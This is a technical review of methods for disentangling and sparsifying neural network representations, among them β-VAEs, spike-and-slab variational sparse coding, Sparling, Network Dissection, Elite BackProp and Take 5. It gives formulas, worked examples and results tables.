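A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) is a generative model made of two networks, an encoder and a decoder, with a narrow layer between them, often of 10 to 50 neurons. The encoder takes an image and computes a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each neuron $i$ in this layer. The neuron's activation is a random draw from the normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The decoder reconstructs the image from the activations. The prior for each neuron's activation is usually a standard normal distribution.

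For an image $x$ with activations $z$, training maximizes

$$\mathbb E_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the encoder's distribution $q(z\mid x)$ for differing from the prior $p(z)$. An ordinary VAE has $\beta=1$, while a β-VAE usually has a larger value. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) treats each neuron as a noisy channel and the average KL divergence as an upper limit on the information the channels carry, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

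### What a neuron costs and what it buys

The KL term is a sum over neurons, to which neuron $i$ contributes

$$\mathrm{KL}_i=\tfrac12\left(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\ln\sigma_i^2\right).$$

A neuron's KL divergence is zero only if its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. The activation is then pure noise, with the same distribution whatever the image. To carry information, a neuron needs a mean that varies between images or a smaller standard deviation, and both raise the KL divergence. Training therefore keeps a neuron in use only if this reduces the reconstruction loss by more than $\beta$ times the neuron's KL divergence.

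A linear example shows where the limit lies. Suppose each neuron encodes one independent, normally distributed factor, which accounts for a variance of $v$ summed over all pixels, and the reconstruction loss is half the squared error. If the neuron leaves a share $s$ of that variance unexplained, the loss is $\tfrac12vs$ and the lowest possible average KL divergence is $\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1s$. The total cost, $\tfrac12vs+\tfrac\beta2\ln\tfrac1s$, is lowest at $s=\beta/v$. If $v$ is smaller than $\beta$, the best choice is $s=1$, which means not using the neuron at all. Three factors of different strength then receive the following amounts of information, in nats:

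| Variance due to the factor | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.30 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons in use | 3 | 2 | 1 |

At $\beta=4$, the neuron for the weakest factor could reduce its loss from 1 to 0.5, but this would add a penalty of 4 × 0.35 ≈ 1.39.

A neuron that switches off in this way is off for the entire dataset. The weight $\beta$ limits how many neurons are used across the dataset, but not how many are active on one input. At $\beta=1$, all three neurons carry information about every image. To tell which neurons a VAE uses, researchers check how much each neuron's mean varies between images. Counting non-zero activations doesn't work, because even an unused neuron outputs a random number that is almost never exactly zero.

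Burgess and colleagues illustrated the effect with pictures of a blurred dot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four neurons, and at some points a small change in one activation made the dot jump or produced two dots. With $\beta=150$, the network used two neurons and the dot moved smoothly.

Burgess and colleagues suggest that the encoder's noise leads each neuron to match one factor, which using fewer neurons does not by itself explain. The noise is independent from neuron to neuron, so the network can encode an important factor precisely and a minor one roughly only if they have separate neurons. In the linear example with variances of 100 and 10 and $\beta=1$, the total loss is 4.45 for the aligned code and 5.01 for a code rotated by 45 degrees. This is the kind of additional assumption that the impossibility theorem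 requires. But if both factors had a variance of 55, the two codes would have the same loss. Horizontal and vertical position affect a drawing about equally, so the argument does not explain why they would separate.

### Raising the allowance during training

A large $\beta$ blurs the reconstruction and removes factors that have only a small effect on the pixels. Burgess and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed weight with an allowance $C$ that grows during training:

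$$\mathbb E_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-\gamma\,\big|\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)-C\big|.$$

With $\gamma=1000$, the KL divergence stays close to $C$, which rose from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps on dSprites. Because of the absolute value, the loss penalizes a KL divergence below $C$ as well as one above it. The idea is that the network will first encode whatever improves the reconstruction most, and then add other factors without disturbing the ones it has learned.

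To find out the order, Burgess and colleagues trained a generator that received the true factors of each dSprites image. It could adjust the scale of each factor and the noise added to it, and had to draw the image from the noisy values. As the allowance grew, more factors appeared in its drawings:

| Allowance | What the generator reproduced |
|---|---|
| Below 5 nats | Only position, with blurred shapes; the allowance was split equally between horizontal and vertical |
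| 7.3 nats | Also scale, which had begun to receive information at about 6 nats |
| 15.4 nats | Also shape |
| 23.8 nats | Also rotation |

Position probably came first because drawing a shape a few pixels out of place causes large errors at many pixels. The experiment shows which factors a limited allowance favours, but it can't show that the network separates them, because they were already separate in the input.

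Burgess and colleagues tested disentangling by training a β-VAE with ten neurons and a growing allowance on a coloured version of dSprites. When they varied one neuron at a time, five changed the vertical position, horizontal position, scale, shape or rotation, three changed the colour, and two had no effect. They judged this from the pictures and did not compute a disentanglement score. They also reported that the reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals by eye. Identifying one of the 737,280 images in the original dSprites takes only 13.5 nats, so an allowance of 25 nats is no longer a tight limit. If the schedule helps with disentangling, the gradual growth is a more likely reason than the final limit.

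*Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces* (2018) gives an example in which the factors have unequal effects. It used images of two balls of different sizes that moved independently, and an allowance that rose to 12 nats. The network separated the two balls' positions in most cases. The paper's explanation is that mistakes about the larger ball added more to the loss, so the network encoded that ball first.

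The schedule also has drawbacks. *ControlVAE* (2020) points out that a large penalty weight can make training concentrate on the KL term and neglect reconstruction. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) argues that a hand-set schedule is hard to control and may harm disentangling when the data change.

### More than 12,000 models

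Alongside the impossibility theorem, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* tests how well such methods work in practice. Locatello and colleagues compared six methods, including β-VAE and the growing allowance, which *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* calls AnnealedVAE. They gave each method six settings, such as six values of $\beta$. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that they trained over 12,000 models on seven datasets with 50 random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's initial weights and other random choices. Six disentanglement metrics produced over 150,000 scores.

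The methods' scores overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently better than the others. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores, and Locatello and colleagues concluded that the settings and the random seed mattered more. They had fixed the six settings in advance, so a method might have done better with different settings.

The strength of a cap on the number of neurons used, and the random seed, can therefore matter more than the cap's form. Trying many strengths and seeds doesn't solve the problem without labels, because a code can reconstruct images well without being disentangled. A person who has labels for some images can compare the runs, but then the result depends partly on the labels. The experiment is less informative about limits on how many neurons are active for each image, since none of the six methods switches neurons off image by image.

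### Capacity against disentanglement

More recent work still faces the same trade-off. Shi (2026), in *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders*, describes it as a conflict between the capacity of single neurons and disentanglement. A weak KL penalty lets each neuron carry more information but tends to mix the factors, while a strong one improves the separation but switches off neurons that the model needs. Shi adds a term to the β-VAE objective that rewards the entropy $H(z_i)$ of each neuron's activations over the dataset:

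$$-\eta\sum_i\big(\delta-H(z_i)\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is a target and $\eta$ is a weight. The term works against a cap because it pushes neurons to take more varied values. Its rationale is that a code's entropy limits how much information it can carry, but noise also has entropy, so high entropy doesn't guarantee information. An unused neuron's activation is standard normal noise, which has an entropy of 1.42 nats, above Shi's target of 1.

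The experiments on dSprites used ten neurons and counted a neuron as active if the variance of its mean exceeded 0.01. Two of the scores, FactorVAE and β-VAE, rate disentanglement from 0 to 1. The FactorVAE score is more sensitive to whether single neurons match single factors, while the β-VAE score is more sensitive to how much information the code retains overall.

| Model | Neurons in use | FactorVAE score | β-VAE score | Reconstruction error |
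|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 6 | 0.745 | 0.573 | 31.2 |
| β = 1, with entropy term | 5 | 0.712 | 0.527 | 19.5 |
| β = 4 | 5 | 0.847 | 0.508 | 29.7 |
| β = 4, with entropy term | 5 | 0.891 | 0.486 | 35.2 |

The entropy term raised the FactorVAE score at $\beta=4$ but lowered it at $\beta=1$, and it lowered the β-VAE score at both. It did not increase the number of neurons used at either setting. Each row of the table is a single run, and Shi warns against reading much into the ranking of reconstruction errors at $\beta=4$. A larger $\beta$ should make reconstruction worse, yet the plain model reconstructed slightly better at $\beta=4$ than at $\beta=1$, which is a sign of how unreliable single runs are. Given Locatello and colleagues' results, differences of 0.03 or 0.04 in a score from one seed are weak evidence.

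In several of Shi's models, one neuron encoded both shape and scale, which have 3 × 6 = 18 combinations. The β-VAE without the entropy term already showed a similar pattern. A neuron with 18 distinct values has more entropy than one with three or six, so the entropy term rewards merging factors that a disentangled code would keep separate.

Shi also removed neurons on purpose, in a VAE that shared its latent space with a classifier of handwritten digits. Whenever the classifier's accuracy exceeded 90%, the procedure dropped the neuron with the lowest entropy from the classifier's input. This reduced the number of neurons from ten to two before the accuracy requirement stopped the procedure. At two neurons, the classifier needed 178 passes through the data with the entropy term and 284 without it. Two neurons were enough for this task, but handwriting also varies in thickness and slant, so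 a classifier can need far fewer neurons than there are factors.

### Model neurons and cells in the visual cortex

*Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang et al., 2021) compares β-VAEs with the brain. It uses recordings from 159 brain cells in a face-selective area of the visual cortex of two macaques as they looked at 2,100 photographs of faces. The models trained on nearly the same faces, mirrored left to right.

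*Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal neurons*, a 2020 preprint by Higgins, Chang and colleagues, explains how the team dealt with the influence of settings and seeds. They trained 400 β-VAEs, using ten seeds for each of 40 values of $\beta$ between 0.5 and 20. Each model had 50 neurons, of which 10 to 50 stayed in use, depending on $\beta$. For the main comparison, the team kept 51 models that scored well on a label-free measure of disentanglement.

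Higgins and colleagues compared each cell with a model by predicting the cell's responses from all the model's neurons, using a regression that favours few non-zero weights. Their alignment score is high if one model neuron receives nearly all the weight and low if many share it equally. The β-VAEs scored higher than every alternative, including ordinary autoencoders and VAEs, face-recognition networks, and the active appearance model, a largely handcrafted description of faces. They also scored about as high as equally small groups of the monkeys' own cells. Replacing the cells' responses with random mixtures of them made the score fall sharply, so the match depends on individual cells and not just on the information in the whole population.

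Sparseness alone did not explain the result, since a random baseline as sparse as the β-VAEs had significantly lower alignment. Across all 400 models, alignment and disentanglement had a correlation of 0.96, and the relationship also held among models with the same $\beta$. However, the team picked β-VAEs for disentanglement but picked most alternatives for how well they met their own training objectives. Given this correlation, that choice must have raised the β-VAEs' alignment, which makes the comparison less even.

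The correspondence was close enough to reconstruct faces. Higgins and colleagues took 62 faces that the models had not seen in training, estimated each model neuron's activation from the single cell that matched it best, and passed the estimates to the model's decoder. This took 12 cells for a β-VAE, 27 for an ordinary VAE and 30 for an autoencoder. According to 300 human judges, the β-VAE's reconstructions were better than the autoencoder's and comparable to the VAE's.

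However, the β-VAEs missed some information. They explained less of the cells' total activity than most of the alternatives did, and a single β-VAE neuron explained more than half as much as all 50 dimensions of the active appearance model for only about 10% of cells. Their neurons were also sometimes hard to name. When another 300 people chose among 17 options for each of 11 neurons, an average of 32% agreed on a label, compared with 12% by chance. Agreement ranged from 11% to 71%. Higgins and colleagues attribute the missing dimensions to the small set of photographs, and found at least twice as many dimensions with a more suitable set. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, a study of the human face network, likewise finds that its model's neurons do not seem to represent details such as the relative position of the eyes or nose.

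### Switching neurons off image by image

Many properties are present in only a few images, and an ordinary VAE has no good way to turn off a property's neuron for the other images. Setting the neuron's mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 reduces its KL term to 0 for an image, but the decoder still receives a random number. The decoder can't distinguish this number from a signal unless another neuron indicates that the property is absent.

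Tonolini, Jensen and Murray-Smith (2020), in *Variational Sparse Coding*, solve this problem with a *spike-and-slab* prior, which combines a spike at exactly zero with a broad normal distribution, the slab. In its simplest form the prior is

$$p(z)=\prod_i\big[\alpha\,\mathcal N(z_i;0,1)+(1-\alpha)\,\delta_0(z_i)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability that a neuron is active and $\delta_0$ is the spike. For every image, the encoder now outputs three numbers per neuron: the mean, the standard deviation and a probability $\pi_i$ of being on. A random draw with this probability decides whether the neuron takes a value from its normal distribution or is exactly zero. The KL divergence becomes

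$$\sum_i\left[\frac{\pi_i}{2}\left(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\ln\sigma_i^2\right)+\pi_i\ln\frac{\pi_i}{\alpha}+(1-\pi_i)\ln\frac{1-\pi_i}{1-\alpha}\right].$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, a neuron that is certain to be on adds 3.0 nats to the loss, plus a term for its value, and one that is certain to be off adds only 0.05. In a layer of 50 neurons, an average of 2.5 are active under the prior. More can be active for a given image if they improve its reconstruction enough, so the loss penalizes the number of active neurons rather than fixing it at k.

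The published model has a more flexible prior, a mixture of several spike-and-slab distributions. *Learning Sparse Sentence Encoding without Supervision* (2020) describes the training objective, which compares the encoder's output for an image with its output for a learned artificial input. The objective also includes a term that keeps the latent variables' average probability of being on close to $\alpha$ for these artificial inputs.

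Tonolini and colleagues designed the training to recover disentangled features as single active neurons, and report that the model can generate new images that share attributes with a given one. *[Re] Variational Sparse Coding* (2019), a reproduction study, summarises the original paper's other claims, which are that the codes improve classification and that the model is much less sensitive to the width of the latent layer. But classification is an indirect test of disentangling, because rotating the latent space mixes the factors without changing the accuracy of the best linear classifier.

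Like the thresholds in JumpReLU, the on-off switch provides no useful gradient. Tonolini and colleagues used a smooth approximation, which can lead to poor gradient estimates, according to *Variational Sparse Coding with Learned Thresholding* (Fallah and Rozell, 2022). Fallah and Rozell instead draw each activation from a continuous distribution and apply a soft threshold, which shrinks it as an L1 penalty would. If they draw from a Laplace distribution, the result follows a spike-and-slab distribution exactly. For example, with a scale of 1 and a threshold of 3, about 5% of the draws remain non-zero.

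A spike-and-slab prior can also work without an encoder. *Enforcing Sparsity on Latent Space for Robust and Explainable Representations* (Li and Han, 2024) trains only a generator and searches for the activations that fit each image by repeated sampling. Its prior is a mixture of two normal distributions centred on zero, one narrow and one wide, and gradually becomes sparser. During the search, the prior pulls weak activations towards zero more strongly than most larger ones. For example, if the two components have equal weight and standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, the pull is about 8.6 on an activation of 0.1 but only 1 on an activation of 1. Weak activations therefore shrink close to zero unless they help to reproduce the image, while strong ones are affected much less. They don't reach exactly zero because the narrow component has some width. Li and Han report that the resulting codes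 keep most of the information, separate meaningful properties and make classification and denoising more robust.

Limiting each image separately has a disadvantage. Two pictures of the same digit may use different neurons, which makes it hard to say what a neuron means for the digit in general. Sangari Abiz, Hosseini and Araabi (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information*, add a loss that makes images of one class use the same neurons. For each pair of images in a class, it compares their on-probabilities neuron by neuron using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence:

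$$\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(\pi+\pi').$$

If a neuron has a 0.9 probability of being on for one picture of a 4 and a 0.1 probability for another, the penalty is 0.37. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal. The method only aligns which neurons are on, so their values can still differ between the two pictures.

On handwritten digits, variational sparse coding without this loss had two neurons active for all ten digits, one for slant and one for vertical compression. With the loss, Sangari Abiz and colleagues also found a neuron for thickness and neurons that only some digits shared. One of these controlled the height of the crossing stroke in 4 and 9, and another controlled the size of the lower loop in 3, 5 and 8. On pictures of clothing, one neuron controlled the length of tops and another controlled the heels of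 boots, sandals and sneakers.

Most of this evidence comes from inspecting generated pictures and charts of each class's average on-probabilities. The charts show that the new method's neurons are consistently on or off within a class, but the loss trains them to behave this way. The method also needs class labels, and it suits properties that all members of a class share. A neuron that distinguishes shirts with a pocket from shirts without one would describe the pictures well, but the loss would penalize it.

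## Image and sequence models with few active or few used neurons

A generative model learns from images alone, while a classifier or a transcription program also learns from labels. The impossibility theorem covers only unlabelled data, so it leaves open whether labels can lead a network to learn the factors behind them. To transcribe a row of digits, a person has to recognise each one, and a network trained only on finished transcriptions might have to do the same.

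### Learning symbols from transcriptions

*Sparling* (Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama, 2023) tested this directly. In its simplest task, each input is a noisy 100-by-100-pixel image of three to six different digits arranged in a rough circle. The output lists the digits counterclockwise, starting from the smallest. The model is trained only on the images and lists, without the digits' positions or pictures of individual digits.

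The network has two parts with a sparse layer between them. The first part processes the image through windows 17 pixels wide and ends in ten *filters*. A filter is a set of weights applied at every position, with one neuron per position, so the sparse layer is 100,000 neurons wide. The second part turns this layer into a list. Ideally, each filter would represent one digit, and one neuron would be active for each digit in the image. An average of 4.5 neurons would then be active, or 0.0045% of the layer's width.

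The sparse layer subtracts a threshold $t_c$ from the pre-activations of filter $c$ and applies a ReLU. After each batch, the threshold moves towards a quantile of the filter's pre-activations:

$$a=\max(z-t_c,\,0),\qquad t_c\leftarrow 0.9\,t_c+0.1\,q_c(1-\delta).$$

Here $\delta$ is the target density, and $q_c(1-\delta)$ is the value that only a share $\delta$ of the pre-activations exceed. Each filter has 100,000 neurons over ten images. At the ideal density, four or five of them are active, which is the number of times a given digit should appear in ten images if all digits are equally common. As with the winner-take-all rule, the number of active neurons can vary from image to image, which suits images with three to six digits.

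Training starts with a high density and lowers it in steps. After every 200,000 examples, the program measures accuracy on validation images. If the accuracy exceeds a target, it multiplies the density by 0.75 and makes the current accuracy the new target. The target also falls by two percentage points between checks, so the density continues to drop even if the tighter limit has made the network slightly worse. Going from half of the neurons active to one in 20,000 takes about 32 reductions.

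The gradual start was essential. Gupta and colleagues measured the output error as the number of edits needed to turn the output list into the correct one, divided by the length of the longer list. Networks trained at the final density from the beginning had an error of 68%, compared with 0.7% for those trained on the gradual schedule. Batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's pre-activations to a standard mean and spread, was just as important. Without it, the best of nine runs had an error of 71%.

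### When recovery is guaranteed

Gupta and colleagues also prove that a network with the right density and a low enough output error must have found the true symbols. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- Symbols never appear close together.
- A symbol's appearance does not depend on its position or on the other symbols, and the background has the same statistics everywhere.
- Every kind of symbol matters. In at least a share $\alpha$ of cases, deleting or replacing one symbol gives another plausible input with a different output.

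The proof relies on the density. If the layer has only as many active neurons as there are symbols, it can go wrong in two ways, by missing a symbol or by using one filter for two kinds of symbol. Because the first part processes only a small window, it would make the same mistake wherever that symbol appeared. The second part would then receive identical codes for inputs that need different outputs, and would get some of them wrong. With more active neurons, the network could identify a digit by a combination of filters, and this argument would fail.

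If the output is wrong on less than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the theorem limits the error in the symbols to $k\varepsilon$, where

$$k=\frac{16\,m_{\max}^2\,A\,n(n-1)}{m\,\alpha^2}.$$

There are $n$ kinds of symbol, with an average of $m$ symbols per input and $m_{\max}$ of the most common kind, and $A$ is the number of positions in the neighbourhood of a symbol. For the digit images, $n=10$, $m=4.5$, $m_{\max}$ is at least 0.45 and $A=33^2$, so $k$ is at least 70,000 even with the most favourable $\alpha$ of 1. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing unless the network gets fewer than one list in 70,000 wrong, and in practice its error rate is much higher. Gupta and colleagues add that some of their test tasks violate the assumption about spacing. The theorem explains why recovery is possible, but the evidence that it happens comes from the experiments.

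### How many symbols the network found

Gupta and colleagues tried two more tasks. In one, the network turns pictures of formulas into code for the typesetting program LaTeX. In the other, it transcribes noisy recordings of five to ten spoken digits, and the test recordings come from speakers it has never heard. Since the network can't know which filter should represent which symbol, the evaluation first finds the best match between filters and symbols. It then compares the first part of the network with one trained directly on labelled symbols:

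| Task | Error on single symbols, learned from transcriptions | Error on single symbols, learned from labels |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in a circle | 1.24% | 0.01% |
| Formulas | 6.55% | 0.12% |
| Formulas, without plus signs and parentheses | 2.96% | 0.10% |
| Spoken digits, training speakers | 5.41% | 0.61% |
| Spoken digits, new speakers | 8.01% | 4.28% |

The network mostly found the right symbols, though labels gave better results. Its failures on formulas fit the third assumption. It never recognised fraction bars and only sometimes recognised parentheses and plus signs, because it could infer the correct code without them.

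The second part of the network also used the symbols as intended. When Gupta and colleagues replaced one symbol with another in the sparse layer, the output changed exactly as expected in 99% of cases for the digit images, 86% for formulas and 93% for speech.

At weaker sparsity, the network transcribed better but separated the symbols less well. With only two or three times the final density, it often confused digits much more. Comparisons with an L1 penalty show how far apart the two kinds of success can be:

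| Method, on the digit images | Active neurons per image | Active neurons not near any digit | Digits represented by the wrong filter | Output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 37,000 | 99.99% | 50% | 0.7% |
| L1, λ = 1 | 4,600 | 99.9% | 48% | 2.9% |
| L1, λ = 2 | 21 | 91% | 46% | 70% |
| L1, λ = 10 | 28 | 98% | 34% | 73% |
| Sparling | 5 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

With the weakest penalty, the network transcribed as accurately as Sparling, although half of the digits had the wrong filter. Low output error therefore indicates a disentangled layer only if the density is also right. Stronger penalties prevented the network from learning the task. A penalty on average activity did no better, leaving at least 100 neurons active per image. Gupta and colleagues report no runs that increased the L1 penalty gradually, so part of Sparling's advantage may come from its schedule.

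The limit has to apply to each filter separately. When all filters shared one threshold, some filters were active more often than others and represented several digits. Giving every filter the same density prevents this, but it works better for digits that are about equally common than for letters in English, where "e" is far more frequent than "z".

Sparling usually transcribed slightly less accurately than the same network without a sparsity limit. Gupta and colleagues suspected that this was because the sparse layer must output a yes or no for every possible symbol. They removed the limit, froze the first part of the network and retrained the second, which closed most of the gap. Among separate runs at the same density on the digit images, those with lower output error also confused fewer digits, so output error can help in choosing a run when there are no labels for the hidden symbols.

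All three tasks use artificial data that largely meet the theorem's conditions. Gupta and colleagues also tried a natural problem, predicting where cells cut and rejoin RNA. The hidden symbols are the sites where proteins bind, and these sites can overlap. The network matched filters to proteins better than chance, but it missed more binding sites than a random baseline did.

### Why a narrow bottleneck mixes features

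Limiting the number of active neurons restricts how much information a layer can pass on, as does narrowing the layer or adding noise to it. Gupta and colleagues argue that narrow or noisy layers often encourage a network to entangle features, because the network has to send them through fewer channels.

Their bound on the information in a sparse layer makes the difference concrete. A layer of $N$ neurons with density $\delta$ can carry at most

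$$N\,[\,h(\delta)+\eta\,\delta\,]$$

bits, where $h(\delta)$ is the entropy of whether a neuron is active and $\eta$ is the information in an active neuron's value. Rounding these values to 16 levels hardly affected accuracy, so Gupta and colleagues set $\eta$ to 4 bits. For the digit images, the bound is about 90 bits at the ideal density and about 250 bits at three times that density.

A layer of 90 binary neurons could also carry 90 bits, but the 100,000 combinations of a digit and a position would have to share those neurons. The sparse layer carries no more information, even though it has a separate neuron for each combination.

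### Comparing filters with labelled image regions

Photographs have no complete list of true symbols to compare with. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a collection of images in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials and labelled whole scenes and textures, while a program had labelled the colours. For each filter, the method works as follows:

1. Record the filter's activations at every position in every image, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed.
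2. Enlarge each map of activations to the size of the image, and mark the area above the threshold.
3. For each of nearly 1,200 concepts, divide the overlap between the marked area and the labelled area by their combined area, summed over the dataset. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
4. Give the filter the label with the highest ratio, and count it as a detector for that concept if the ratio exceeds 0.04.

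If a filter marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 800, and the two areas share 300, the IoU is 300 / 1,500 = 0.2. An overlap of just 70 pixels would also pass, with an IoU of 0.0405, even though 93% of the marked area would not be lamps. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, but the label "lamp detector" can still describe a filter that responds mostly to other things. The method also ignores all but the strongest 0.5% of activations, so, like auto-interpretation scores based on a neuron's strongest examples, it misses what weaker activations respond to.

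Human raters checked the method's labels for AlexNet, an early image classifier. In the last convolutional layer, they judged the method's label a good description for 71% of the filters that people found interpretable, compared with 91% for labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because the collection has few labels for simple patterns.

Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The rotation preserved the layer's information but reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%. Individual filters therefore matched human concepts much better than arbitrary directions in the latent space did, even though this network had no added cap on active neurons. This may be because its ReLUs keep activations non-negative, which also favours separate factors in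 Whittington and colleagues' theory, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

Width also mattered, as many more concepts had detectors after Bau and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 filters. They also simplified the layers after it, so width was not the only change, and accuracy was half a percentage point lower. Going to 1,024 or 2,048 filters added few new concepts, either because the network could not separate any more or because the task did not require them.

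Batch normalisation, which Sparling needs, made AlexNet's filters much less interpretable. Bau and colleagues suggest that it lets a network rotate its latent space more easily during training. In Sparling, the threshold comes immediately after the normalisation and discourages such rotations.

### A few filters for each class

In 2021, Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi, in *Elite BackProp*, added a penalty that ties each class of images to a small group of filters. During training, the method adds up each filter's average activation on the images of each class. The K filters with the highest totals are the class's "elite". The loss includes

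$$\lambda\sum_i\sum_j w_{j,c_i}A_{ij},\qquad w_{j,c}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if filter } j \text{ is in the elite of class } c\\ D_{j,c}/D_{K,c} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the average activation of filter $j$ on image $i$, $c_i$ is the image's class, $D_{j,c}$ is the filter's total for class $c$, and $D_{K,c}$ is the total of the weakest elite filter. Suppose K is 2 and four filters have totals of 50, 40, 30 and 4 for highways. The top two incur no penalty on highway images, the third has a weight of 0.75 and the fourth a weight of 0.1. The penalty is thus heaviest on filters that narrowly miss the elite. It works like an L1 penalty whose strength depends on the class, and it doesn't set a fixed active count.

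Kasioumis and colleagues applied it to the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, pretrained on ImageNet, with K = 25. They used two small datasets, one with three kinds of road and one with six kinds of animal. To measure interpretability, they reduced each filter to active or inactive and built a decision tree that imitates the network. They then counted the filters the tree uses and measured its *fidelity*, which is how often it agrees with the network.

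| Dataset and method | Network accuracy | Filters used by the tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, ordinary training | 87.5% | 44 | 82% |
| Roads, penalty on average activity | 88.9% | 19 | 84% |
| Roads, top-k | 89.3% | 31 | 86% |
| Roads, Elite BackProp | 89.5% | 12 | 90% |
| Animals, ordinary training | 86.5% | 54 | 58% |
| Animals, penalty on average activity | 87.9% | 42 | 59% |
| Animals, top-k | 91.9% | 48 | 71% |
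| Animals, Elite BackProp | 89.2% | 26 | 73% |

On the road images, the penalty on average activity made the layer almost exactly as sparse as Elite BackProp did, but the decision tree needed more filters and reproduced the network's outputs less accurately. Grouping the filters by class therefore seems to help beyond making the layer sparse. But a short set of rules does not show that each filter represents one property, since a filter that responds to both trees and traffic signs can appear in a rule as easily as one that responds only to trees.

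The evidence that the extra training made filters more selective consists of example images. One filter responded to trees, roads and cyclists before the extra training and only to trees afterwards. Another stopped responding to trees but still responded to traffic signs. Kasioumis and colleagues cite *Network Dissection* to justify choosing a late layer but did not use it to score their filters, so it is hard to know how typical these examples are.

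### Five features for each decision

Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, limited the number of neurons that a decision uses. Many image classifiers end with a layer of *features*, each of which is the average of one filter's activations over the image. The score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the features $f_j$:

$$y_c=\sum_j W_{cj}f_j+b_c.$$

In ResNet-50, a standard image network, every class has a weight for each of 2,048 features. Norrenbrock and colleagues reduced this to 50 features in total and an average of at most five per class:

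1. Train the whole network, with an extra loss that rewards features for responding to different places in the image.
2. Fit a classifier with a strong penalty on its weights, and relax the penalty until the classifier uses a new feature. Add that feature to the selection and start again, until there are 50.
3. Fit a sparse classifier to the selected features, with an average of no more than five non-zero weights per class.
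4. Fix these weights and fine-tune the rest of the network so that the features adapt to them.

None of these steps limits how many features are active at once, so all 50 can be active on every image. The network also has to compute a score for every class to find the highest. For 200 species of bird, the last layer has about 1,000 non-zero weights instead of 409,600. A person can look up which five features count towards a given species, but explaining why it scored higher than another species may involve five more.

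The accuracy of ResNet-50 fell only slightly:

| Dataset | All 2,048 features for every class | 2,048 features, five per class | 50 features, five per class | 50 features, five per class, before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-2011) | 86.6% | 86.5% | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| Birds (NABirds) | 84.4% | 84.0% | 81.7% | 79.8% |
| Aircraft | 91.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% | 89.8% |
| Cars | 93.6% | 93.3% | 92.0% | 91.1% |
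| ImageNet | 76.1% | 76.7% | 72.8% | 44.8% |

Fine-tuning was most important on ImageNet, where 50 features have to distinguish 1,000 classes. Choosing five of the 50 features gives about 2.1 million combinations, more than enough for the classes, but the original features were not well suited to these combinations.

When the classifier could use all 2,048 features, many of those it used contributed to only one class. With only 50 features, classes have to share them, so a feature can't simply detect one species. This sharing is a benefit of limiting the number of neurons ever used, but the same limit could also cause one feature to combine unrelated properties.

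To find out what the features represent, Norrenbrock and colleagues used the CUB-2011 dataset, in which people had labelled attributes such as "red wing". For each feature and attribute, they took the feature's average on images with the attribute, subtracted its average on images without it, and divided the difference by the feature's full range. In an example model, some features matched colours and one matched a needle-shaped bill, while others matched no particular attribute. The bill feature had a non-zero weight for all four species in which needle-shaped bills were common.

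This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one model and attributes of birds tend to occur together. If species with needle-shaped bills also share a body shape, a feature that responds to the body would score well for the bill. The loss for different places is limited in a similar way, because a bill's colour and shape are separate factors in the same place. Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that one feature can refer to several things and that matching all 50 features to human concepts remains difficult. Later models in this line are Q-SENN, QPM and CHiQPM.

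### Do classifiers need neurons for single classes?

Many studies of image networks look for class-selective neurons, which respond much more strongly to one class than to others. Switching off such a neuron in a trained network shows whether the network relies on it, but not whether the network had to learn class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training by adding a loss term that rewards or penalises it.

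Penalising selectivity raised the test accuracy of ResNet-18 by more than 2% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the penalty could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and almost to zero with an accuracy loss of about 2%. Rewarding selectivity significantly lowered accuracy in every network and dataset tested.

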